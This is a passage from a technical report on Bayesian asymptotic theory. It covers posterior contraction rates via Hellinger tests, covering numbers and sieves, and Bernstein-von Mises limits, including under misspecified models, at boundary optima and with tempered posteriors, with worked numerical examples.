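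Localisation still works if we bound the integral outside the neighbourhood from above and the evidence from below, both with exponents of order nδ_n², where δ_n is the neighbourhood's radius. Hypothesis tests give the upper bound, and a short lemma gives the lower bound.

### Hellinger distance, covering numbers and sieves

Let p0 be the density that generates the data. The Hellinger distance h(p, q) between two densities satisfies

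h²(p, q) = ∫ (√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

The Hellinger distance is zero if the densities agree and never exceeds √2. For two coins with heads probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, where a sum replaces the integral, it is 0.10. The squared Hellinger distance is at most the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and in regular models it is about half the excess loss near the truth.

The Hellinger distance determines how well tests can separate distributions. Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé proved that if two convex sets of distributions (sets that contain every mixture of their members) are at least h apart in this distance, some test on n observations has both error probabilities at most exp(−nh²/2). A Hellinger ball is convex, but the region outside it is not, so we cover that region with small balls, test p0 against each one, and reject p0 if any of the tests does.

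The rate this construction gives depends on how many balls we need. The covering number N(δ) of a set is the smallest number of balls of radius δ that cover it, and the entropy is log N(δ). For a bounded set in d dimensions, N(δ) is of order δ^(−d), so the entropy is about d log(1/δ).

Sets of functions are much larger than sets described by finitely many parameters. One example is the set of functions from [0, 1] to [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. We can approximate each function by dividing the interval into 1/δ pieces of length δ and rounding the function's value at the start of each piece down to a multiple of δ. From one piece to the next, the rounded value can only rise by δ, stay the same or fall by δ, so about (1/δ) × 3^(1/δ) step functions are enough to approximate every function in the set to within 2δ. At δ = 0.01 that is about 5 × 10⁴⁹ step functions. The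 entropy grows like 1/δ instead of log(1/δ). For functions with s bounded derivatives, it grows like (1/δ)^(1/s).

Some models, such as the normal distributions with any real mean, have infinite covering numbers. A sieve avoids this problem because it is a sequence of subsets of the model, one for each sample size, that have finite covering numbers and contain nearly all of the prior mass. For a normal mean with a standard normal prior, the sieve can be the interval from −R_n to R_n with R_n of order √n δ_n.

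### The contraction theorem

Theorem 2.1 of Ghosal and colleagues has four conditions, for some constant C > 0:

- Radius: δ_n → 0 and nδ_n² → ∞.
- Entropy: the logarithm of the covering number of the sieve, with balls of radius δ_n, is at most nδ_n².
- Sieve: the prior mass outside the sieve is at most exp(−(C + 4) nδ_n²).
- Prior mass: the prior gives probability at least exp(−C nδ_n²) to the densities p for which log(p0/p) has an average of at most δ_n² and an average square of at most δ_n², both under p0.

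The posterior mass at Hellinger distance Mδ_n or more from p0 then tends to zero in probability, for some fixed constant M.

A smaller radius makes both the entropy condition and the prior-mass condition harder to satisfy. If it takes exp(nδ_n²) balls to cover the model and the prior spreads its mass evenly over them, each ball receives about exp(−nδ_n²), which is what the prior-mass condition requires with C = 1. A prior that favours some regions gives less mass to others, and the posterior may contract more slowly if the true parameter lies in one of those. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the radius, so a slow rate may also result from a loose lower bound on the prior mass.

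### How the proof works

The expected likelihood ratio of p to p0 under p0 is at most 1, and this expectation typically equals 1 however far p is from p0. Averaging alone therefore cannot show that the outside integral is small. The likelihood ratio of a distant density is tiny for most samples but enormous for rare ones, which the tests remove.

Divide the part of the sieve beyond Mδ_n into shells, with shell j covering distances from jMδ_n to (j + 1)Mδ_n. If M is at least 2, the entropy condition ensures, up to constants, that exp(nδ_n²) balls of radius jMδ_n/2 cover each shell. Each ball lies at least jMδ_n/2 from p0, so the test against it has errors of at most exp(−j²M²nδ_n²/8). The combined test then rejects p0 wrongly with probability at most

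exp(nδ_n²) × the sum over j ≥ 1 of exp(−j²M²nδ_n²/8)

This tends to zero if M² > 8, because each single test is then accurate enough to pay for the number of tests.

We now count only samples for which the combined test accepts p0. As in Schwartz's proof, weighting an average under p0 by the likelihood ratio turns it into an average under p, so the expected outside integral is at most the prior mass outside the sieve plus exp(−M²nδ_n²/8). If M² ≥ 8(C + 4), this bound is at most 2 exp(−(C + 4)nδ_n²).

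The lower bound on the evidence comes from Lemma 8.1 of the paper. Take any prior that puts all its mass on the densities in the prior-mass condition. The lemma states that, for every c > 0, the evidence divided by the likelihood at p0 falls below exp(−(1 + c) nδ_n²) with probability at most

1/(c² nδ_n²)

By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the log evidence is at least a sum of n independent terms, each the average of log(p(X_i)/p0(X_i)) over the prior. Each term has mean at least −δ_n² and variance at most δ_n². The sum can therefore fall below −(1 + c)nδ_n² only if it is at least c nδ_n² below its mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of this is at most nδ_n²/(c nδ_n²)², which is the stated bound.

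The actual prior gives these densities a probability of at least exp(−C nδ_n²). Applying the lemma with c = 1 to the prior restricted to them shows that the evidence is at least exp(−(C + 2) nδ_n²), except with probability 1/(nδ_n²). Dividing the bound on the outside integral by this one gives

expected posterior mass outside ≤ 2 exp(−(C + 4) nδ_n² + (C + 2) nδ_n²) = 2 exp(−2nδ_n²)

on the samples where the test accepts p0 and the evidence bound holds.

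The evidence lemma is the step that needs nδ_n² → ∞. The lemma bounds its failure probability by 1/(nδ_n²), which would not tend to zero if nδ_n² were bounded. A larger M reduces the test errors but doesn't change this bound. At nδ_n² = 100, the bound is 1 per cent. Under stronger conditions on the ratio p0/p, the paper replaces Chebyshev's inequality with an exponential one, and the posterior then contracts with probability one.

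### The rate for a smooth function

Suppose the square root of the density on [0, 1] has s bounded derivatives. The entropy is of order (1/δ)^(1/s), and the smallest radius that satisfies the entropy condition solves

(1/δ_n)^(1/s) = nδ_n², that is, δ_n = n^(−s/(2s+1))

For s = 1 this is n^(−1/3), or 0.01 at a million observations. The table ignores constant factors.

| Model | Rate | Radius at n = 10⁶ | nδ_n² | Observations for radius 0.001 |
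|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | n^(−1/3) | 0.01 | 100 | 10⁹ |
| s = 2 | n^(−2/5) | 0.0040 | 16 | 3 × 10⁷ |
| s = 5 | n^(−5/11) | 0.0019 | 3.5 | 4 × 10⁶ |
| Regular, finite-dimensional | n^(−1/2) | 0.001 | 1 | 10⁶ |

The quantity nδ_n² acts as an effective number of parameters. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate this with a prior on densities whose logarithm is a spline, a function made of J polynomial pieces. A density with s derivatives lies at a distance of order J^(−s) from the nearest such density. Estimating J coefficients requires nδ_n² to be at least of order J, so the estimation error is at least of order √(J/n). The two errors balance at J = n^(1/(2s+1)). For s = 1 and n = 10⁶, this means about 100 pieces, and both errors are about 0.01.

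There must also be a prior that puts enough mass near every possible true density. One construction in the paper covers the model with brackets, which are pairs of lower and upper bounding functions, using the smallest number N that suffices at precision δ_n. Rescaling each upper function to integrate to one gives N densities, and the prior for sample size n is uniform on them. A weighted mixture of these priors over all n gives a single prior that works at every sample size. For each n, one of the N densities is close to p0, and the mixture gives it probability at least 1/N times the weight for that n. Using upper functions keeps p0/p bounded, so closeness in Hellinger distance implies a small excess loss.

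No posterior can contract faster than the best estimator converges. If the posterior puts nearly all its mass within δ_n of p0, then the ball of radius δ_n with the most posterior mass also holds nearly all of it. The two balls must therefore overlap, so the centre of the second ball, used as an estimate, is within 2δ_n of p0. Since no estimator converges faster than n^(−s/(2s+1)) uniformly over densities with s derivatives, no posterior can contract faster than that uniformly over the same densities.

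### When the prior is the bottleneck

Shen and Wasserman (2001), in *Rates of Convergence of Posterior Distributions*, independently obtained a similar theorem. They bound the largest likelihood ratio outside the neighbourhood with a bracketing entropy integral rather than with tests. Their rate is the larger of two quantities, one determined by the size of the model and the other by the prior mass near the truth. If the prior mass is too small, the data do not overcome the prior's influence, even in large samples.

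Shen and Wasserman's main example is regression with normal errors and an unknown function whose Fourier coefficients η_j satisfy a bound on the sum of j^(2s) η_j². The prior first draws a random cut-off, then gives each coefficient up to the cut-off a normal distribution with variance j^(−2s−1), keeping only functions that satisfy the bound. With this prior, the posterior converges at the rate n^(−s/(2s+1)). Without the cut-off, each term j^(2s) η_j² has prior mean 1/j, so the sum diverges and the prior gives the set of allowed functions probability zero. Variances that shrink faster fix this, but the proof then yields a slower rate, and they conjecture that the posterior does converge more slowly.

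*Posterior contraction rates in Sobolev norms and Bayesian derivative estimation* (Dolera, Favaro and Giordano, 2026) gives a formula for the effect of a mismatched prior. If the truth has smoothness s and a Gaussian series prior has smoothness a, the paper's rate for a one-dimensional density is n^(−min(a, s)/(2a+1)). With s = 3 and n = 10⁶, a matching prior gives a radius of 0.0027. A prior that is too rough, with a = 2, gives 0.0040, and one that is too smooth, with a = 6, gives 0.041. Oversmoothing slows contraction more here because the prior puts very little mass on functions as rough as the truth.

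The rates allowed by entropy and prior mass can also differ only slightly. In an example of Ghosal and colleagues, each observation records only whether an event happened before a random inspection time. The entropy allows a rate of n^(−1/3), but the bound on the mass of a Dirichlet process prior gives n^(−1/3) (log n)^(1/3), which is 2.4 times larger at n = 10⁶. They leave open whether the prior or their estimate of its mass causes the logarithmic factor.

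### Recovering 1/√n in finite dimensions

Theorem 2.1 does not give the 1/√n rate in a model with finitely many parameters. With d parameters, the prior mass near the truth is of order δ_n^d, so the prior-mass condition again gives a radius of order √(log n/n). For a normal mean with a uniform prior on [−1, 1] and C = 1, the radius is about 2.5/√n at n = 10⁶ and 3.5/√n at n = 10¹².

As before, the logarithm comes from comparing the outside region as a whole with a small neighbourhood. The entropy condition counts the balls needed for the entire sieve, and the proof bounds the prior mass of the outside region by 1. Theorem 2.4 of the same paper makes both comparisons local:

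- The entropy condition applies to each shell of densities at distances between r and 2r from p0, for every r ≥ δ_n, with balls of radius proportional to r.
- The prior mass at distances between jδ_n and 2jδ_n, divided by the prior mass of the neighbourhood in the evidence lemma, is at most exp(j²nδ_n²/16) for all large j.

The sieve condition also becomes a ratio of prior masses, and nδ_n² only has to stay above some positive constant.

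In a regular model with d parameters, both conditions hold with δ_n equal to a multiple of 1/√n. If the Hellinger distance lies between A and B times the Euclidean distance between parameters, at most (12B/A)^d distributions within 2r of the truth can be at least r apart. This bound does not depend on r, whereas the covering number of the whole model grows like r^(−d) as r shrinks. The ratio of prior masses grows only like j^d, far below the exponential growth allowed.

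The proof sums over the shells, as in the finite-dimensional argument based on excess loss. On shell j the test errors contribute exp(−j²nδ_n²/8) times the prior mass of the shell, and the evidence lemma contributes a factor of exp((1 + c) nδ_n²). The prior-mass ratio uses up half of the test exponent, so the posterior mass of the shell is at most

exp(−nδ_n² (j²/16 − 1 − c))

Because nδ_n² may now be bounded, we first choose c large enough to make the failure probability 1/(c²nδ_n²) as small as we like. The sum over shells beyond J then tends to zero as J → ∞, so the conclusion holds for every multiple M_n → ∞ and not for a fixed M.

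The theorem gives the rate in Hellinger distance, which can differ from the rate for the parameter. For example, a density on [0, 1] might be twice as high to the right of an unknown point θ as to the left of it. Moving θ by a small amount Δ gives a density whose squared Hellinger distance from the original is proportional to |Δ|, not Δ². A Hellinger radius of order 1/√n therefore locates the jump to within order 1/n.

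### Dependent data

The proof uses independence only to construct the tests and to bound the variance of the log-likelihood ratio. *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions for Noniid Observations* (Ghosal and van der Vaart, 2007) therefore assumes that suitable tests exist and requires the log-likelihood ratio over the whole sample to have mean and variance of at most nδ_n². Chebyshev's inequality then gives the same failure probability as before.

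For independent observations with different distributions, as in regression at fixed points, the distance is the square root of the average squared Hellinger distance. For Markov chains, in which each observation depends on the previous one, the distance compares transition densities. The chain must be mixing, meaning that dependence between distant observations fades, because otherwise the variance could grow faster than n. The conditions are simplest for a function observed in white noise. The excess loss over the whole sample is n/2 times the squared distance between the two functions, so the same norm works for the tests, the entropy and the prior mass.

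### Wrong models

If the model is wrong, the tests must compare each density p with p*, the density in the model closest to p0 in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The ordinary tests then fail because the average of p/p* under p0 can exceed 1. For example, suppose the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 2, but the model assumes variance 1 and an unknown mean θ. Here p* has θ = 0, and the average likelihood ratio of θ to 0 is exp(θ²/2) per observation. At θ = 0.5 this is 1.13, and over 100 observations it is about 270,000.

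Raising the ratio to a power below 1 solves the problem. In this example, the average of (p/p*)^(1/4) is exp(−θ²/16), which is below 1 for every θ ≠ 0. Kleijn and van der Vaart build their theorem on such powers. Their covering number counts the convex sets needed to cover each shell around p*, where every density p in a set must satisfy, for some power α between 0 and 1,

average of (p/p*)^α under p0 ≤ exp(−r²/4)

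For each convex set used to cover a shell around p* with inner radius r, there are tests with errors of at most exp(−nr²/4). The posterior contracts to p* at the rate δ_n if the logarithm of the number of sets needed is at most nδ_n² for every r > δ_n, and the prior mass near p* is at least exp(−C nδ_n²). As in the correctly specified case, a second theorem that uses ratios of prior masses recovers the rate 1/√n for finite-dimensional models.

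If the model is convex, the average of p/p* under p0 is at most 1 for every p in the model. Ordinary covering numbers then suffice, with a Hellinger distance that weights each point x by p0(x)/p*(x). Kleijn and van der Vaart apply this to mixtures of normal distributions whose means lie in a bounded interval, with a Dirichlet process prior. If p0/p* is bounded, the posterior contracts at the rate log n/√n, although the model has infinitely many parameters. The rate is this fast because normal mixtures are so smooth that their entropy grows only like (log(1/δ))².

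### Weaker conditions

The evidence lemma requires a bound on the average square of log(p0/p) only to apply Chebyshev's inequality, but this requirement excludes some simple models. In an example of Kleijn and Zhao, the data are integers k ≥ 2 with probabilities proportional to 1/(k^a (log k)³), where a ≥ 1 is unknown. If the truth is a = 1, the log ratio for any other a grows like log k. Its average involves the sum of 1/(k (log k)²), which is finite, but its average square involves the sum of 1/(k log k), which is infinite. The neighbourhood in the prior-mass condition then contains only the truth, so any prior with a density gives that neighbourhood probability zero.

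Kleijn and Zhao replace the requirement on the average square with the condition that, for each p outside the Hellinger ball, the average of p/q under p0 stays bounded as q ranges over the neighbourhood. It is then enough for ordinary excess-loss neighbourhoods to have prior mass at least exp(−C nδ_n²), and the theorem gives a rate for the heavy-tailed example.

Tempered posteriors need no entropy condition, and Castillo uses them to work with prior mass alone. Suppose we raise the likelihood to the power 1/2. The average of √(p/p0) under p0 is the integral of √(p p0), which equals 1 − h²(p, p0)/2 if p0 is positive wherever p is. Over n observations, the expected tempered likelihood ratio is therefore at most exp(−nh²(p, p0)/2). This bound holds for each density separately and decreases with its distance from p0, so the proof needs no tests or covering. The evidence lemma still applies, and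 the tempered posterior contracts at a rate that depends only on the prior mass near p0.

### Stronger distances

Tests can separate densities that are far apart in Hellinger distance, but densities close in that distance can have very different derivatives. For example, adding 0.01 sin(200πx) to a function on [0, 1] changes the function by 0.007 in root-mean-square distance and its derivative by 4.4. The Sobolev norm of order k measures a function and its derivatives up to order k, so converting a Hellinger rate into a Sobolev rate usually loses accuracy. Tests with exponentially small errors may not exist for the Sobolev distance.

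Dolera, Favaro and Mainini (2023), in *Strong posterior contraction rates via Wasserstein dynamics*, replaced tests with the average distance between the truth and a parameter drawn from the posterior. If the expected value of this average is δ_n, then by Markov's inequality the expected posterior mass beyond M_nδ_n is at most 1/M_n, so δ_n is a contraction rate. They split the average into two parts: its value when the statistics that summarise the sample equal their population means, and a term that measures how much the posterior moves when those statistics fluctuate. The function in the exponent of the first part is not random, so a version of Laplace's method for infinite-dimensional integrals applies.

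For density estimation, this approach at first gave slower rates than the best possible and required a prior adapted to the Fisher information at the truth, which the statistician does not know. The 2026 paper removes both limitations for infinite-dimensional exponential families. If a prior matches the smoothness s of a density in d dimensions, the posterior contracts in the Sobolev norm of order k < s at the rate

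n^(−(s−k)/(2s+d))

which is the best possible. With s = 3, d = 1 and n = 10⁶, the radius is 0.0027 for the function itself and 0.019 once the norm includes the first derivative. The theorem covers Gaussian series priors only. For the supremum distance, which is the largest gap between two functions at any point, Castillo's 2024 notes give results in specific settings and describe a general theory as still lacking.

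## What shape does the posterior take inside the neighbourhood?

A contraction rate gives the width of the posterior but not its shape. For regular models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein-von Mises theorem gives the shape. If the model contains the source and the prior density is continuous and positive near θ0, the total variation distance between the posterior and the normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance I(θ0)⁻¹/n tends to zero in probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, trace the result from Laplace through proofs by Sergei Bernstein in 1917 and Richard von Mises in 1931 to Lucien Le Cam, who used its present name in 1953.

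The limit does not depend on the prior, but a strong prior can affect the posterior even when n is large. For the coin with 60 per cent heads and a uniform prior, the posterior's distance from the normal distribution is about 0.11/√n, or 0.0011 at 10,000 tosses. With the Beta(50, 50) prior, the posterior mean lies about 10/n below θ̂, and the distance is about 8/√n, which is 0.08 at 10,000 tosses and 0.008 at a million.

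The theorem matters in practice because it implies that 95 per cent credible sets and 95 per cent confidence sets agree when the model is correct and n is large. A credible set has posterior probability 0.95, while a confidence set comes from a rule whose sets contain θ0 in 95 per cent of samples. The two agree because the variance of the limiting normal distribution equals the variance of θ̂ across samples. For 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, both run from about 0.57 to 0.63.

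### Localisation is the first step

The proof restricts the posterior to a shrinking ball, compares it with a normal distribution there, and adds up the errors.

Restricting a distribution to a set and renormalising it changes it, in total variation, by exactly the mass outside the set. When the set is the ball of radius M_n/√n around θ0, with M_n growing slowly to infinity, this mass vanishes for the posterior because the contraction rate is 1/√n. It also vanishes for the normal distribution.

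Inside the ball, let w = √n(θ − θ0) and Δ_n = √n(θ̂ − θ0). For a single parameter,

nK_n(θ) = ½ H₀ w² − H₀ w Δ_n + remainder

where H₀ is the curvature of K at θ0, which equals the Fisher information if the model is correct. Completing the square gives ½ H₀ (w − Δ_n)² plus a constant, which is the exponent of a normal distribution centred at θ̂. If the log-likelihood has bounded third derivatives, the remainder is at most of order M_n³/√n, so it vanishes if M_n grows more slowly than n^(1/6). That is the upper limit of Laplace's window again, since the radius is then much smaller than n^(−1/3). The prior is continuous, so it is nearly constant on the ball.

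Now suppose that the remainder and the change in the log prior add up to at most η anywhere on the ball. Apart from a constant, the posterior density then differs from the normal density by a factor between e^(−η) and e^η. Normalising both densities over the ball can contribute another factor of the same size, so the total variation distance between the restricted distributions is at most 1 − e^(−2η), which is below 2η. Altogether,

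distance from the normal ≤ posterior mass outside + 2η + normal mass outside

For the coin at 10,000 tosses and a ball of three posterior standard deviations, the bound is about 0.08, roughly 75 times the actual distance. The bound is this loose because it uses the largest error anywhere on the ball and does not account for cancellation between errors on the ball's two sides.

Kleijn and van der Vaart prove the theorem without third derivatives. They assume only that the remainder tends to zero uniformly over |w| ≤ M for each fixed M, a condition called local asymptotic normality. This weaker condition covers the model with density ½ exp(−|x − θ|), whose logarithm has a kink at θ = x. They first prove the approximation for each fixed M, then let M grow slowly enough that the error still vanishes.

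### Miller's two theorems

Laplace's formula applies to one fixed function f, whereas the average negative log-likelihood f_n changes with every new observation. Miller provides the version for a sequence of functions. His Theorem 4 assumes that the prior density is continuous and positive at θ0, and it has two conditions:

- Quadratic form: f_n(θ) = f_n(θ_n) + ½ (θ − θ_n)ᵀ H_n (θ − θ_n) + r_n(θ − θ_n), where θ_n → θ0, the matrices H_n converge to a positive definite matrix H₀, and |r_n(x)| ≤ c₀|x|³ for all x within a fixed radius and all large n.
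- Separation: outside any ball of fixed radius around θ_n, f_n eventually exceeds f_n(θ_n) by at least some positive amount.

Under these conditions, the posterior concentrates at θ0, Laplace's formula holds for the evidence, and the posterior distribution of √n(θ − θ_n) converges in total variation to a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix H₀⁻¹.

The proof uses the dominated-convergence argument from Laplace's method, with the cubic bound on the remainder in place of derivatives. Let x = √n(θ − θ_n). The remainder then adds at most c₀|x|³/√n to the exponent. This bound tends to zero for each fixed x, and close to θ_n the remainder cancels only part of the quadratic form. Farther out, separation makes the likelihood ratio exponentially small in n, which outweighs the factor n^(d/2) from the change of variable.

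Theorem 5 replaces the quadratic form with conditions on derivatives. On some bounded open set around θ0, the functions f_n must have continuous third derivatives with a common bound and converge pointwise to a limit f whose second derivative at θ0 is positive definite. As in Theorem 3, separation requires either that the compact-set conditions hold for a set inside that open set, or that every f_n is convex and the gradient of f at θ0 is zero. The conclusions of Theorem 4 then hold with H₀ = f″(θ0).

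The step from Theorem 5 to Theorem 4 uses only real analysis. If the third derivatives of f_n have a common bound, pointwise convergence of f_n implies uniform convergence of f_n and its first two derivatives. Minimisers θ_n of f_n therefore approach θ0, f_n″(θ_n) approaches f″(θ0), and Taylor's theorem gives the cubic bound.

The coin satisfies the convex option because f_n is convex, its third derivative is bounded on any interval that stays away from 0 and 1, and the observed share of heads converges to θ0 with probability one. Miller verifies the conditions for a broad class of standard models, including the normal, Poisson and binomial. Because the theorems concern non-random sequences, convergence holds for almost every infinite sequence of data, which is stronger than convergence in probability.

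Theorem 4 requires more smoothness than Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem. For the density ½ exp(−|x − θ|) and an odd number of observations, f_n has its minimum at the sample median θ_n and rises near it like |θ − θ_n|/n. A cubic bound cannot cover this linear term, so Theorem 4 does not apply, but the posterior is still asymptotically normal by Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem.

### Right centre, wrong width

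None of these theorems requires the model to contain the distribution that generated the data. If the model does not contain it, the posterior still concentrates at θ0 and approaches a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nH₀), but this variance no longer matches the variance of θ̂ across samples.

To find that variation, use the fact that the scores s(X_i) sum to zero at θ̂. Expanding the sum around θ0 gives

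√n(θ̂ − θ0) ≈ (1/H₀) × (1/√n) × (s(X_1) + … + s(X_n))

The average score at θ0 is zero. If H₀ is the curvature of the expected loss at θ0 and J₀ is the average squared score there under the source, then for large n the variance of θ̂ is approximately J₀/(nH₀²). The posterior variance is approximately 1/(nH₀), which depends only on the curvature, while the variance of θ̂ also depends on how much the scores fluctuate. The two variances are equal when the model is correct, because then J₀ = H₀. With several parameters, the covariance matrix of √n(θ̂ − θ0) is approximately H₀⁻¹J₀H₀⁻¹, called the sandwich covariance.

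Kleijn and van der Vaart give an example with a normal model of variance 1 and data whose true variance is σ². Here H₀ = 1 and J₀ = σ². The 95 per cent credible interval is the sample mean plus or minus 1.96/√n, and it contains the true mean with probability P(|Z| ≤ 1.96/σ), where Z is standard normal.

| Standard deviation σ of the data | Coverage of the 95 per cent credible interval |
|---|---|
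| 0.5 | 99.99 per cent |
| 1 | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 67 per cent |
| 5 | 30 per cent |
| 10 | 16 per cent |

The row for σ = 5 describes the waiting-time model from the beginning of the report if the waits are exponential with a mean of five minutes. At 10,000 observations, the interval extends 0.02 minutes to either side of the sample mean, which has a standard deviation of 0.05 minutes. The interval stays too narrow relative to this standard deviation as more data arrive, because both shrink like 1/√n.

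The error can also differ between parameters of the same model, so a single posterior can be overconfident about one quantity and too cautious about another. According to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), the posterior variance of a linear combination of parameters can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the variance of its estimate, depending on the source. *Variational bagging* (2025) concludes that ordinary credible sets generally lack valid coverage when the model is wrong.

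The same mismatch can arise when the model is correct but the exponent is not its log-likelihood. Miller shows this for products of conditional densities such as the pseudolikelihood. Each factor is correct, so the posterior concentrates at θ0, but the factors may be correlated. H₀ is the sum of the variances of their scores, whereas J₀ is the variance of the sum. In the extreme case where the likelihood counts every observation twice, H₀ doubles and J₀ quadruples, and the 95 per cent interval covers θ0 only 83 per cent of the time.

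Miller's Theorem 8 gives conditions for credible sets to have correct coverage. The rescaled posterior and the rescaled error of the estimate, √n(θ0 − θ_n), must have the same limiting distribution, and the credible sets, rescaled in the same way, must converge to a fixed set. Miller does not apply the theorem to his examples because he expects these conditions to hold only under a correct model or in special circumstances.

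The centre of the posterior remains usable, since Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that the posterior mean and median have the same limiting distribution as θ̂, with the sandwich covariance. A valid confidence set can therefore use θ̂ or the posterior mean as its centre and an estimate of the sandwich covariance for its width. Alternatively, one can rescale the posterior around its centre until its covariance matches the sandwich.

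### Optima on the boundary

The normal limit requires the loss to be quadratic near θ0. At a boundary optimum, as with the coin restricted to θ ≤ 0.5, the loss may instead be linear, for example K(θ) ≈ b|θ − θ0| for allowed θ near θ0 and some b > 0. The level ε_n must still satisfy nε_n → ∞, but it now corresponds to a radius of ε_n/b. The neighbourhood may therefore have radius M_n/n for any M_n → ∞, instead of M_n/√n.

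In the example from the 2006 paper of Kleijn and van der Vaart, the data are standard normal, but the model allows only normal distributions with variance 1 and mean θ ≥ 1. The closest parameter is θ0 = 1. With w = n(θ − 1) and sample mean X̄,

nK_n(θ) = w (1 − X̄ + w/(2n))

As n grows, X̄ and w/(2n) vanish and only w remains. If the prior density is continuous and positive at 1, the posterior of n(θ − 1) approaches the exponential distribution with mean 1. At 10,000 observations, about 95 per cent of the posterior mass lies between 1 and 1.0003, whereas a 95 per cent interval around an interior optimum would extend 0.02 to either side. The posterior concentrates near 1 even though the mean of the data is one standard deviation away.

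The random fluctuation has a standard deviation of 1/√n per unit of w, so it disappears from the limit. At an interior optimum, the fluctuation remains of the same order as the drift and determines where the normal distribution is centred.

An optimum on the boundary can have the same effect even when the model is correct. *The Bernstein–von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (Bochkina and Green, 2012) starts from a form of medical imaging in which a detector counts particles emitted by a radioactive tracer. The unknown tracer concentrations cannot be negative, and many may be zero. In the simplest case, the counts are Poisson with a single rate θ ≥ 0, and the true rate is θ0 = 0. Every observation is then zero, so the likelihood is exp(−nθ) and the slope of the loss is 1.

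The prior's behaviour at the boundary now affects the posterior's limiting shape. If the prior density near zero is proportional to θ^(a−1) for some a > 0, the posterior density of w = nθ approaches a Gamma density proportional to w^(a−1) e^(−w), which is exponential when a = 1. The posterior mean is about a/n, so a small enough a brings the estimate arbitrarily close to the true value of zero. Bochkina and Green conclude that, for some models, the efficiency of estimation on the boundary appears to be unbounded.

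Coverage here also depends on which credible interval is used, unlike in a regular, correct model. For a = 1, the interval that leaves 2.5 per cent of the mass on each side runs from 0.025/n to 3.7/n and never contains the true value. The interval from zero to 3/n also has 95 per cent of the mass, but it always contains the true value.

The loss can be quadratic, rather than linear, near an optimum on the boundary. Suppose the data are normal with mean zero and variance one, and the model correctly allows every mean θ ≥ 0. The average score at θ = 0 is zero, the loss is θ²/2, and the posterior is approximately a normal distribution centred at the sample mean and cut off at zero. Its width is still of order 1/√n, but its shape varies between samples. The posterior mean is 0.80/√n if the sample mean is exactly zero, and 0.37/√n if the sample mean is −2/√n.

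Bochkina and Green's theorem combines the two cases for a model with several parameters. The posterior has Gamma limits on the scale 1/n in the directions where the loss is linear, and a normal limit on the scale 1/√n in the remaining directions, which the prior may truncate or reshape. The two groups of directions are asymptotically independent given the data. In the imaging problem, both kinds of boundary behaviour can occur in the same image.

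### Raising the likelihood to a power

A tempered posterior is proportional to π(θ) exp(−nαK_n(θ)), so nα replaces n. For a fixed power α in a regular model, the limit is a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nαH₀), so tempering widens the posterior without moving its centre.

Widening the posterior can correct the coverage of a misspecified one-parameter model. With α = H₀/J₀, the posterior variance becomes J₀/(nH₀²), which is the variance of θ̂. The waiting-time model with σ = 5 requires α = 1/25. In a model with several parameters, a single power α rescales the variance in every direction equally, so it cannot correct both a variance that is too small and one that is too large.

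Many methods choose α from the data, and the chosen power may shrink as n grows. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, by Ruchira Ray, Marco Avella Medina and Cynthia Rush, establishes two thresholds for such powers, 1/n and 1/√n. If α tends to zero but nα → ∞, the posterior is asymptotically normal with mean θ̂ and variance 1/(nαH₀). If also α√n → ∞, the posterior mean is asymptotically equivalent to θ̂, meaning that √n times their difference tends to zero. Between the two thresholds, the posterior is asymptotically normal but its mean is not asymptotically equivalent to θ̂. Watanabe's powers of order 1/log n lie far above both thresholds.

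Both thresholds follow from a short calculation for the normal mean. Let the data have mean θ0 and variance 1, and let the prior be normal with mean m and variance 1. Multiplying the prior by the tempered likelihood gives a normal posterior with

mean = (nα X̄ + m)/(nα + 1), variance = 1/(nα + 1)

The posterior mean therefore differs from X̄ by (m − X̄)/(nα + 1).

The normal limit requires this shift to be small relative to the width of the posterior. The ratio of the two is about (m − θ0)/√(nα), which vanishes if nα → ∞. The variance also approaches 1/(nα) only in that case. If nα stays at a constant c, the posterior approaches a normal distribution with mean (cθ0 + m)/(c + 1) and variance 1/(c + 1). It then does not keep narrowing as n grows, and its limit is centred on θ0 only if m = θ0.

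Equivalence to the maximum-likelihood estimate requires the shift to be negligible relative to the sampling error of X̄, which is 1/√n. The ratio of the two is about (m − θ0)/(α√n), which vanishes only if α√n → ∞. In the intermediate range, the posterior is so wide that the shift can be negligible relative to its width and still be much larger than the sampling error.

The table takes n = 10,000, X̄ = θ0 = 0 and m = 2.

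| Power α | nα | Posterior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Shift in posterior standard deviations | Shift in sampling standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| n^(−1/4) = 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.0020 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| n^(−1/2) = 0.01 | 100 | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| n^(−3/4) = 0.001 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 18 |
| n^(−1) = 0.0001 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 100 |

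The row for n^(−3/4) is in the intermediate range, although 0.60 is not yet small. At n = 10⁸, the same power gives a shift of 0.2 posterior standard deviations, or 198 sampling standard deviations. As n grows, the shift tends to zero when measured in posterior standard deviations and to infinity when measured in sampling standard deviations.

The posterior is also not guaranteed to be normal at the lower threshold. For the coin with a uniform prior, the tempered posterior is Beta(αh + 1, α(n − h) + 1), where h is the number of heads in n tosses. If nα = 1 and the share of heads tends to 0.6, the posterior approaches the skewed distribution Beta(1.6, 1.4) as n grows. Ray and colleagues prove more generally that when the prior is conjugate, meaning that its family also contains the posterior, the limit of the tempered posterior stays in that family.

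The thresholds hold beyond the normal mean, including under a wrong model. Ray and colleagues show that the posterior mean differs from θ̂ by a term of order 1/(nα). For one parameter, Laplace's method gives the leading part of that term as

(1/(nα)) × ( g′/(g f₂) − f₃/(2f₂²) )

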